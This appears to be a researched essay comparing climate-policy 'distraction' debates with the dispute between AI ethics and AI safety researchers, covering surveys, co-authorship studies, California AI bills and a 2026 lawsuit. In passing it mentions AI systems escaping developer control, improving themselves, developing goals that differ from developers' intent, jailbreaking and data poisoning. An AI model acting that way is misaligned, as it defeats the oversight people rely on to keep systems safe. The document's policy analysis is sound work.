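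These differences were small compared with the effect of people's earlier views. Every group in the UK experiment also read at least one recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the adaptation text lowered support for emissions cuts compared with reading nothing.

The most detailed study of this kind looked at farmers, who both produce emissions and suffer from the weather. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers in early 2023. Some watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version explained how cover crops help limit climate change, and another explained how they make a farm more resilient to it. A control group saw no video. The farmers then rated their support for an agreement between the government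 and farmers' unions to reduce agricultural emissions.

Of the 369 who answered that question, 54 per cent of the control group supported the agreement, compared with 66 per cent of those who saw the mitigation video and 75 per cent of those who saw the adaptation video. Only the adaptation group differed clearly from the control group. But the adaptation group had been more favourable before the video, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 in the control group. Afterwards the averages were 4.92 and 4.47. The difference before the video was small enough to be chance, but it may account for much of the difference afterwards.

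Byfuglien and her colleagues also checked whether the farmers applied for a cover-crop subsidy that year. Almost half had said they intended to, but only 16 per cent did, and the videos made no difference. Farmers who took part in the survey could win one of five gift cards worth about €90 each, but this gave them no reason to answer one way or the other.

Cover crops are also a favourable case because they both store carbon and protect the soil. They are like the river gauges in the town model, which made prevention and protection more useful to each other. A video about a flood barrier would be a harder test, because a barrier does not reduce emissions.

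Byfuglien and colleagues report that Urban and colleagues ran five experiments in four countries in 2021. In two of them, people who first thought about adaptation became more favourable to mitigation. *Hand in hand* reports two European surveys, of 616 and 309 people, in which those willing to cut emissions were usually also willing to prepare for the effects of warming, and for similar reasons. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people see mitigation and adaptation as rivals.

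### The same fear about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It would cost little compared with large emissions cuts but would leave the greenhouse gases in the air. Many people therefore fear that even discussing it will weaken the will to cut emissions. Climate advocates once had the same fear about adaptation.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans in March 2022. The researchers thought that earlier studies disagreed partly because participants could guess what was being tested. So they told people that the study was about current topics and gave everyone texts on abortion and gene editing, plus a third on solar geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism, depending on their group. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions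 about the texts and could give the money to a charity. They could also click on a link to a real climate petition.

| Outcome | Solar geoengineering text | Emissions cuts text | Racism text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

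None of the differences was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. Reading about solar geoengineering changed the share of people who gave to the climate charity by less than five percentage points, and average support for a carbon tax by less than 0.21 points. They called this strong evidence that no meaningful effect exists. The results do rule out a collapse in support. But only about 15 per cent of people gave to the charity, so a fall of four percentage points, which the results don't rule out, would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors.

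*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, by Merk and Wagner, reports a June 2018 experiment with advertisements seen by about 340,000 Facebook users. A large American environmental group let the researchers run the advertisements on its page. They compared messages about clean technology with similar messages about solar geoengineering by counting how many people "liked" the group. About 1.9 per cent did, and mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference in any of the four audiences.

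Their 2019 experiment on newsletter sign-ups is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. Among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89 to 1.32 per cent after advertisements that mentioned solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. That is a fall of roughly a third to more than a half. Moderates also signed up less, while the smaller falls among conservatives could have been due to chance.

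This is not clear evidence of risk compensation either. Two of the advertisements asked people to support work on the new technologies, so those who ignored them may simply have disliked the idea. The other two, which told readers not to "be distracted" by the technologies and asked for help with emissions cuts, also did badly, perhaps because the message was more complicated. When Merk and Wagner used almost the same texts to ask for likes, the results were mixed, and one of the warnings against distraction did better among moderates than the plain message about emissions. Merk and Wagner caution that behaviour on Facebook may not reflect people's wider opinions. Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which Wagner used to co-direct, paid for part of the research.

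Other studies have had mixed results. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, one American experiment found less support for mitigation after people read about geoengineering, though the size of the effect depended on how it was described. Another found more support for a carbon tax, and a German study found that people became more willing to pay for emissions cuts. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found that balanced information had no average effect on support for mitigation among 2,509 Americans. Nobody seems to have combined these experiments in a meta-analysis. *Identifying drivers of the acceptance and rejection of geoengineering* (de Jager, 2025) pooled 40 studies, but it examined what makes people accept the technology.

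Together, the experiments suggest that a large fall in public support is unlikely, but they don't test the people who set carbon taxes. SRM360's overview, *Facts and Myths*, accepts that most surveys and games find no loss of support but warns that powerful actors could still use geoengineering as a reason to slow emissions cuts. Peeters (2025) argues in *Doubling down on emissions reductions* that relying on geoengineering or adaptation does deter mitigation.

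An economic model shows how this could happen without any change in public opinion, so that surveys would not detect it. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), everyone expects governments to use solar geoengineering once the carbon dioxide in the air passes a known level. As a result, the carbon tax falls, and so does research into clean energy and carbon removal. The government in the model does less because it expects less damage, just as the council repaired its dam less once it could raise its houses. If geoengineering might suddenly stop, letting the suppressed warming return, research into carbon removal recovers strongly because only removal can end the dependence on geoengineering.

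Policymakers may also misjudge the public. In a laboratory game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering became available, but players acting as policymakers partly expected them to. A minister who wrongly believes that voters have lost interest in emissions cuts may drop the cuts.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction claim in AI. It reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one, so the total was 10,800 people.

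Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

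Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Hoes and Gilardi separated these questions after the first experiment because they realised that "capable of causing" mixed likelihood with seriousness.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

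One result from the second experiment does fit the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of a random selection, found a slight rise of 0.11 points. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though the effect is worth testing again.

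In all groups of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. This shows that a few dramatic headlines do not make people forget about familiar harms.

Several years of headlines might distract people even if a few minutes of reading did not. Participants answered straight after reading, whereas campaigners, companies and journalists repeat their messages for years and decide which stories people see at all. The headlines also warned of catastrophe, which is different from arguing that bias matters less. Most importantly, participants could rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a minister with one free hour has to choose between them.

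When Hoes and Gilardi presented the study, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

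### Warnings that move people to act

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI policy, ran a test that does make messages compete. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

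Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Google searches showed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even during major safety events, while searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

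This makes it hard to believe that warnings of extinction have drawn the public's attention away from present harms. But the method can only rank messages against each other. The extinction message could rank last and still persuade many people, and the survey did not measure whether hearing it makes anyone less willing to act on jobs. It is also easier to say that a message would make you sign a petition than to sign one, as the Norwegian farmers showed with their subsidy.

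Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because they want to prevent catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and the same rules could later cover more dangerous systems. They admit that a campaign might win only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. But if they are right, present harms are the best route to public support for AI safety, and advocates who belittle those harms are making a tactical mistake.

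Experts do not agree on one main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27 per cent. Concentration of power got 24 per cent and disinformation 22 per cent.

### Grants, laws and a summit

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction claim about institutions step by step. Even if investment in AI rose after the warnings of extinction, the warnings may not have caused the rise, because ChatGPT explains both the investment and the new worry about where AI was heading. And if the warnings did cause it, more investment need not mean less attention to bias. The paper accepts that distraction could happen if people talk only about abstract future systems and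 play down current harms, or if executives resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

American policymakers were still addressing other concerns about AI soon after the letters of 2023, which suggests that extinction had not pushed those concerns aside. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI systems, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

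The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle present harms, which they thought other international bodies and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies and governments do the work. But a summit has room for only a few discussions, and most of those on risk at this one went to one side's concerns.

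Grants for AI ethics also went up. The table divides each grant by the number of years it covered.

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR, Gebru's institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

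Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, three months after the extinction statement. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but did not say over how many years.

These figures rule out a sudden loss of support, at least for the best-known groups, but they are weaker evidence against a slower one. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have been made before the letters. Ford and MacArthur had also supported AI ethics for years, and donors with no settled view would be more likely to switch. The grants might also have been larger if nobody had mentioned extinction.

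A field's budget can also grow and still be much smaller than another's. In 2021, the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute $4.2 million, about four times what the Ford Foundation promised DAIR that year for three years of work. Ethics researchers can fairly resent that difference, but it does not show that AI safety took their money, because Musk would probably not have given the $4.2 million to DAIR.

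Google searches offer a rough measure of attention. After the warnings of spring 2023, people searched for most of the leading AI ethics researchers and organisations about as often as before, or more often. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, a rise in searches about existential risk went with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fewer about copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in copyright still rose strongly over the period, so at worst it rose less than it might have. The model assumes that no hidden event drove several of these searches at once, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in a year with so much AI news.

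The AI governance researcher who collected much of this evidence in late 2023 is closer to the safety camp and called each part of it weak on its own. The best reason to suspect a real trade-off is the reported cuts to companies' ethics teams that Lazar and Nelson described. A company pays all its teams from the same budget, so it could easily have moved money from ethics to AI safety. Internal budgets would show whether this happened, but companies rarely publish them.

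### A fight over status

Some people who fear extinction from AI think the distraction claim is not really about attention or money. They argue that if limited newspaper space were the problem, any subject would distract from any other, yet hardly anyone says that talking about incompetent police officers distracts from corrupt ones. If anything, a scandal about one makes editors more interested in the other, and the extra articles displace stories on unrelated subjects, such as property prices.

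Calling one cause a distraction from another sounds natural when their supporters are opponents. An American progressive might well say that a war on drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, because those who want to send soldiers usually disagree with progressives about everything else. On this view, accepting the warnings about extinction means admitting that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong, which would give Yudkowsky's side more standing and Gebru's side less on every question about AI. Ethics researchers who think the safety camp cares little about bias would then have good reason to expect bias to get less attention.

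This explains why each camp worries so much more about the other than about sport or celebrity news, which a simple shortage of attention does not. It also suggests that safety advocates should avoid presenting their work as an alternative to work on present harms, as most already do. But like Häggström's theories about ethicists, it is an untested guess about motives.

It also underrates how the dispute looks to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. To such a person, talk of extinction is more like a claim that demons have possessed the police than a report on police incompetence. A reformer who had to use her ten minutes on television to discuss demons would have no time left for police reform, and she would object even if she had no interest in anyone's status.

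Status and resources are hard to separate, because status decides who gets invited to advise a minister. The two fields do compete for resources at the margin. A technology reporter who writes about extinction this week is probably not writing about biased hiring, even if the newspaper publishes more about AI over the year. A research council with one grant left to award must turn somebody down. The claim about distraction is most plausible where the total is fixed before anyone decides how to divide it, as it was for the four roundtables at the British summit.

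## How far the two AI camps work apart and together

Groups that compete for a minister's time can still write papers or campaign together. AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely engage with each other in print, although the best-known figure for their separation is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 2024, AI safety groups have found political allies among unions, child-safety groups and consumer advocates, who distrust large technology companies for many of the same reasons as the ethics camp.

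### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept every paper that used at least one. Many of these papers were unrelated to either field, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove them. When they checked 120 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with more than 90 per cent. The filtered set contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

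They built a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of these links join two people from the same camp. They use this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. If the camps were the same size and people ignored them when choosing co-authors, the share would be about 50 per cent.

To test whether chance could explain the result, Roytburg and Miller kept the network's links fixed and randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels a thousand times. Fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced homophily as high as the real network's.

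But shuffling the labels cannot correct for how authors got them. Each label depends on the terms in an author's papers, and co-authors share papers. Suppose two people write a paper together on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and each also writes one other paper. The joint paper supplies half the evidence for both labels, so the two will probably end up in the same camp even if neither cares which camp a co-author belongs to. Shuffling removes this link between labels and shared papers, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if nobody preferred their own side. A fairer test of each pair would label both authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

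The treatment of mixed authors is also unclear. The network leaves out everyone with a single paper, so mixed authors make up about half of it. Roytburg and Miller give separate homophily figures of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. These figures fit with the overall 83.1 per cent only if every link counted joins people labelled simply "safety" or "ethics". But by the paper's definition, someone who has used only safety terms can't have written a paper with someone who has used only ethics terms, because a joint paper's terms count for both. Homophily among such authors would therefore be 100 per cent. Presumably Roytburg and Miller sorted the mixed authors into the nearer camp for this calculation, but they don't explain how.

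The lists of terms are also broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "AI robustness", and the ethics list includes "hate speech" and "copyright". An engineer who builds a filter for insulting posts may count as an ethics researcher without having taken a side in the dispute over extinction risk.

### The people in the middle

According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps, but the results behind this claim count authors instead of papers. Roytburg and Miller took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, found the shortest chain of co-authors joining each pair, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected people.

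| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| The same 5%, after removing the top 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% |
| Cross-camp pairs joined within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Nearly all of the concentration remains when the labels are shuffled. Research networks normally have hubs, such as the head of a large laboratory, and most routes between any two groups run through them. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the camps extremely fragile because removing the best-connected authors shrinks it so much, but it shrinks about as much with shuffled labels.

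The last row is better evidence of a divide, since fewer cross-camp pairs are within five steps of each other than chance would produce. However, the divide is modest. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within seven steps, cross-camp pairs are nearly as well connected as pairs from the same camp.

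Only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5 per cent) use terms from both lists, but half of the authors in the network use both across their papers. Many researchers evidently do some work of each kind but rarely combine the two in one paper.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields study. The March 2026 version covers 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, five fewer in total than the later version. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned up to three risks from a list. Nobody repeated this coding, so another reader might have assigned some risks differently.

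They found almost no safety papers on unequal environmental damage from AI, on collecting people's data without consent, or on the gap between how fair a system is and how fair it seems. Almost no ethics papers covered AI agents colluding, outsiders tampering with the reward signal that trains a system, or mesa-optimisation, in which a system develops a goal during training that differs from the one its developers set.

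Other subjects appear in both fields, though researchers usually approach them with different questions.

| Shared subject | Main concern in AI ethics | Main concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Whether people can understand an automated decision and act on it | Whether researchers can understand, monitor and control the model |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests capture poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
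| Training data | Where it came from, and whether it is stolen or abusive | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Changing conditions | Whether a fair system stays fair | Whether a reliable system stays reliable |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm | How to keep systems robust throughout their use |

Both fields have also begun to study jailbreaking and the deliberate poisoning of training data, which used to be mainly safety subjects.

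Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then measured whether the fields were converging. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

Safety papers may have become more like ethics papers because safety researchers took up subjects that ethics researchers already studied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform, which would make the papers look more alike even if their subjects hadn't changed. Such tools were not widely used before late 2022, so they can't explain any earlier convergence. A comparison with papers from an unrelated field, such as soil science, would help distinguish the two explanations. If those papers also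 became more like the ethics papers, the writing tools would be the likelier cause.

The two fields seem to engage little with each other's work, even though they study similar subjects. In the later version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort papers by how they treat the other field, from attacking it to building on it. Going by their percentages, only about 160 of the 3,555 papers engage with the other field at all. This is the clearest sign of separation in either study, although the model's classifications matched human checks on 272 papers only moderately well. The papers that do engage mostly discuss values and governance, and seldom the engineering of models.

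About 32 papers were written mainly to discredit the other field, and 26 of them came from the ethics side. This is consistent with Häggström's impression that most of the open hostility comes from that side. But those 26 are less than 2 per cent of the ethics papers, so a typical ethics researcher ignores AI safety rather than attacking it.

### A bill in California

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies take precautions against catastrophe when they built AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Scott Alexander told the story of the bill on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but his account is partisan because he drew on anonymous sources who had campaigned for it.

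The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. The last of these wanted the state to build a public computing cluster so that academics could train useful models without asking investors for money. As Alexander understood it, the campaigners had made a deal to put both sets of demands into one bill.

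Supporters gave very different reasons for backing the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that they feared severe risks from the next generation of AI and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, pointed out that some of the actors who backed it dismissed the idea of catastrophe altogether. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from AI company employees, who described a single range of risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction.

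OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic became supportive after the senator adopted some of its suggestions. Some opponents used a version of the distraction claim. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* likened the bill to *The Terminator* and urged lawmakers to deal with "real-life bad actors and harms" instead. Andrew Ng, who had once compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" rather than the concrete risks of actual applications.

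An argument that AI ethics researchers had made against AI companies thus became useful to those companies, just as the case for adaptation had been useful to opponents of emissions cuts. This doesn't mean the ethics researchers were wrong or wanted the bill to fail. One way to judge whether the industry groups meant what they said is to see how they lobby on bills about biased hiring and surveillance, where the harm is not hypothetical.

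The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system. He asked for a bill about AI that companies use in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, which is closer to the ethics camp's view of regulation. He also pointed to 17 other AI bills he had recently signed, including measures on election deepfakes and watermarks.

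Some people concerned with present harm were angry about the veto, though it could easily be read as a win for them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes Accountable Tech, a non-profit, which called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". The group said that AI tools already threatened democracy, civil rights and the environment, and might cause other catastrophic harms.

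### An alliance of convenience

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front". The front would back a bill combining SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and warned that AI safety would become one more left-wing cause. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on issues such as audits, transparency and whistleblowers.

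The socialist press surprised Alexander, who had assumed the left would never accept such an alliance. An article in *Jacobin* described the contest over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, had thought most claims about AI were hype until he used the tools himself, and he now feared engineered viruses as well as deepfakes. Alexander thought the safety side had changed too, because it now worried about bioterrorism and inequality as well as runaway superintelligence. He also realised some critics had sincerely believed safety advocates were working for the technology companies, and he thought the fight over SB 1047 had shown this to be false.

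The next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's proposal in its content and to Wiblin's in its supporters. It required the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected employees who reported dangers. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would also create CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support from civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic.

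In September 2025 Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations urged Newsom to sign. Most of them worked on child safety, privacy or the power of technology companies, and they cited lawmakers' failure to regulate social media before it harmed a generation of young people. Their letter mentions neither extinction nor discrimination, the two camps' best-known concerns. Leaving these out probably made the letter easier for a group such as the Parents Television and Media Council to sign.

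Newsom signed the bill five days later. Its supporters had given up a good deal by then. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill no longer gave contractors whistleblower protection or required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally.

SB 53 helped the safety camp more than the ethics camp. Both had reason to want protection for critics inside companies, but the law covers only employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself. It would probably not protect a researcher who warned that her company's language model promoted racism, as Gebru did at Google.

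### State laws and superintelligence

The two sides had a more obvious shared interest in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked rules on biased hiring as well as bills like SB 53. Encode and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, both opposed it, as did many state attorneys general. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The victory only preserved powers that states already had, and it did not last long, because in December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

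The two camps need less agreement to defend state AI laws than to write them. Someone campaigning for fair hiring and someone campaigning against runaway AI can both want California to keep its powers, even if they disagree completely about how the state should use them.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked for a more specific commitment, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Hinton to former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

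The condition about public support, which the 2023 letter lacked, partly addresses the ethics camp's complaint that a few technologists were deciding for everyone. But the statement still rests on the premise that companies might build superintelligence, and people who consider superintelligence a marketing story have little reason to sign a ban on it. The statement did more to broaden the safety camp's support across party lines than to bring in the camp's academic critics, and it had no legal force.

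### A consumer case about extinction

In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that they wanted a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs were the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that also campaigns on digital privacy.

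The case rests on California's law against unfair competition, which people more often use against misleading advertisements and hidden fees. The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke it by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. They also say that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, much less "ones that could kill us all", and they quote warnings from the companies' own executives as evidence. Such warnings, which critics had seen as free advertising, may now hurt the companies.

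The plaintiffs also say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This is a distraction claim, but they are making it against the companies rather than other campaigners. It probably matters to the case because private plaintiffs under this law must show a loss of their own.

The list of complaints shows whose concerns shaped the suit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, names five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

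- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers are not on the list. The safety camp has gained experienced consumer advocates and a way to challenge the companies without waiting for Congress, and the consumer groups have gained a case with much higher stakes than an ordinary product complaint. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. The judge may well doubt that a law on business practices gives a court the power to halt a whole field of research.

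### Signing together and writing together

Cooperation has grown faster in politics than in research. Within about two years, AI safety groups sponsored a bill with one progressive partner, then campaigned with more than twenty child-safety and privacy groups, and then sued five companies alongside a national consumer organisation. In research, less than 5 per cent of papers engage with the other field. The two fields' papers are becoming more similar in content, but this may be partly because of software that polishes prose.

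The comparison is somewhat unfair to researchers, however, because writing a paper together takes months and requires agreement on what counts as evidence. An organisation can sign a letter quickly and for its own reasons. The actors, for example, backed a bill on catastrophic risk because they feared AI would copy their voices.

Most of the safety groups' political allies also took no part in the 2023 quarrel. Unions, parents' groups and consumer lawyers share the ethics camp's view of large companies, but few of them publish at its conferences. Safety groups have found partners who care about present harm, but they have not settled their dispute with the scholars who study it. A survey asking researchers in both fields which of these campaigns they support would show how far the cooperation extends to them.

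A shared opponent is also an unreliable basis for an alliance, because opponents change. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53 alongside unions and AI safety groups. Fourteen months later it was a defendant in a suit that the Alliance for Secure AI helped bring.

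## What would reduce the conflict

A shared opponent brought AI safety groups together with unions and parents' groups, but several scholars have looked for a firmer basis for cooperation between the ethics and safety camps. Most of their proposals predate the quarrels of 2023. Climate policy has tried something similar to nearly all of them, so its record gives some idea of how they might turn out.

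### A different dividing line

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought AI researchers should instead divide over why they do their work. "Intellectualists" would pursue AI for its own sake, and "societalists" for the good of society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side. Baum illustrated this by rewriting Crawford's 2016 article, which had described superintelligence as a distraction. In his version the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", which draws attention away from both biased algorithms and existential danger.

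Societalists would start by making concern for society a normal part of AI research. Baum observed that scientists and engineers often care more about a project's intellectual merit than its social value. He suggested focusing first on subjects such as discrimination and self-driving cars, which researchers and officials already took seriously. People who got used to asking whom their work might hurt would probably keep asking as AI became more powerful. Societalists could also work on technical methods that prevent accidents in both weak and strong systems, and bring AI experts into government, where they would be useful however the technology developed.

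The plan offers more to futurists than to presentists. Baum expected some people who began with present harms to reflect on ethics and come to care about future generations, but he didn't describe how futurists might come to care about discrimination. An ethics researcher might reasonably dislike a plan that treats her field as a place to recruit futurists.

The climate dispute also suggests that a common purpose is not enough to prevent distrust. Supporters of mitigation and of adaptation all wanted to protect people from warming, and they shared a treaty from 1992, yet they kept distrusting each other for years. Baum suggests that laws could use very general wording, and mentions a rule telling developers to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such a rule would stay relevant even if the technology changed completely, but almost any company could claim to comply. The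 climate convention's promise of "adequate" adaptation measures was just as durable and as hard to enforce.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had a more modest aim in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They wanted researchers to see how the two sets of issues connect and what each camp could use from the other's work. Researchers who study present harms, for instance, could benefit from the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. An adviser drafting rules for automated welfare decisions would want to know whether AI agents will soon handle whole claims by themselves.

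Information of this kind can correct misunderstandings, but the climate dispute was only partly a misunderstanding. Many advocates still treated adaptation as a threat even after Resources for the Future published a book on both approaches in 1989. Governments changed course when emissions cuts fell short of their hopes and poor countries pressed their claims. Studying how two approaches are connected can also show that they compete, as economists found with mitigation and adaptation, though this is less likely for the two AI camps.

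### One policy, different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. People reach such an agreement when they settle what to do without settling why. Two judges with different theories of law might both rule that the police needed a warrant, one because she values privacy and the other because he thinks an old precedent requires it. Governments did something similar when they accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights despite having very different philosophies.

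Stix and Maas recommend this approach when people are unlikely to resolve a disagreement soon but face an urgent practical problem. They thought AI met both conditions and suggested four areas for agreement: research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe. One person might want to restrict that last technology because companies exploit their users today, and another because they fear a future government would use it to make its own values permanent.

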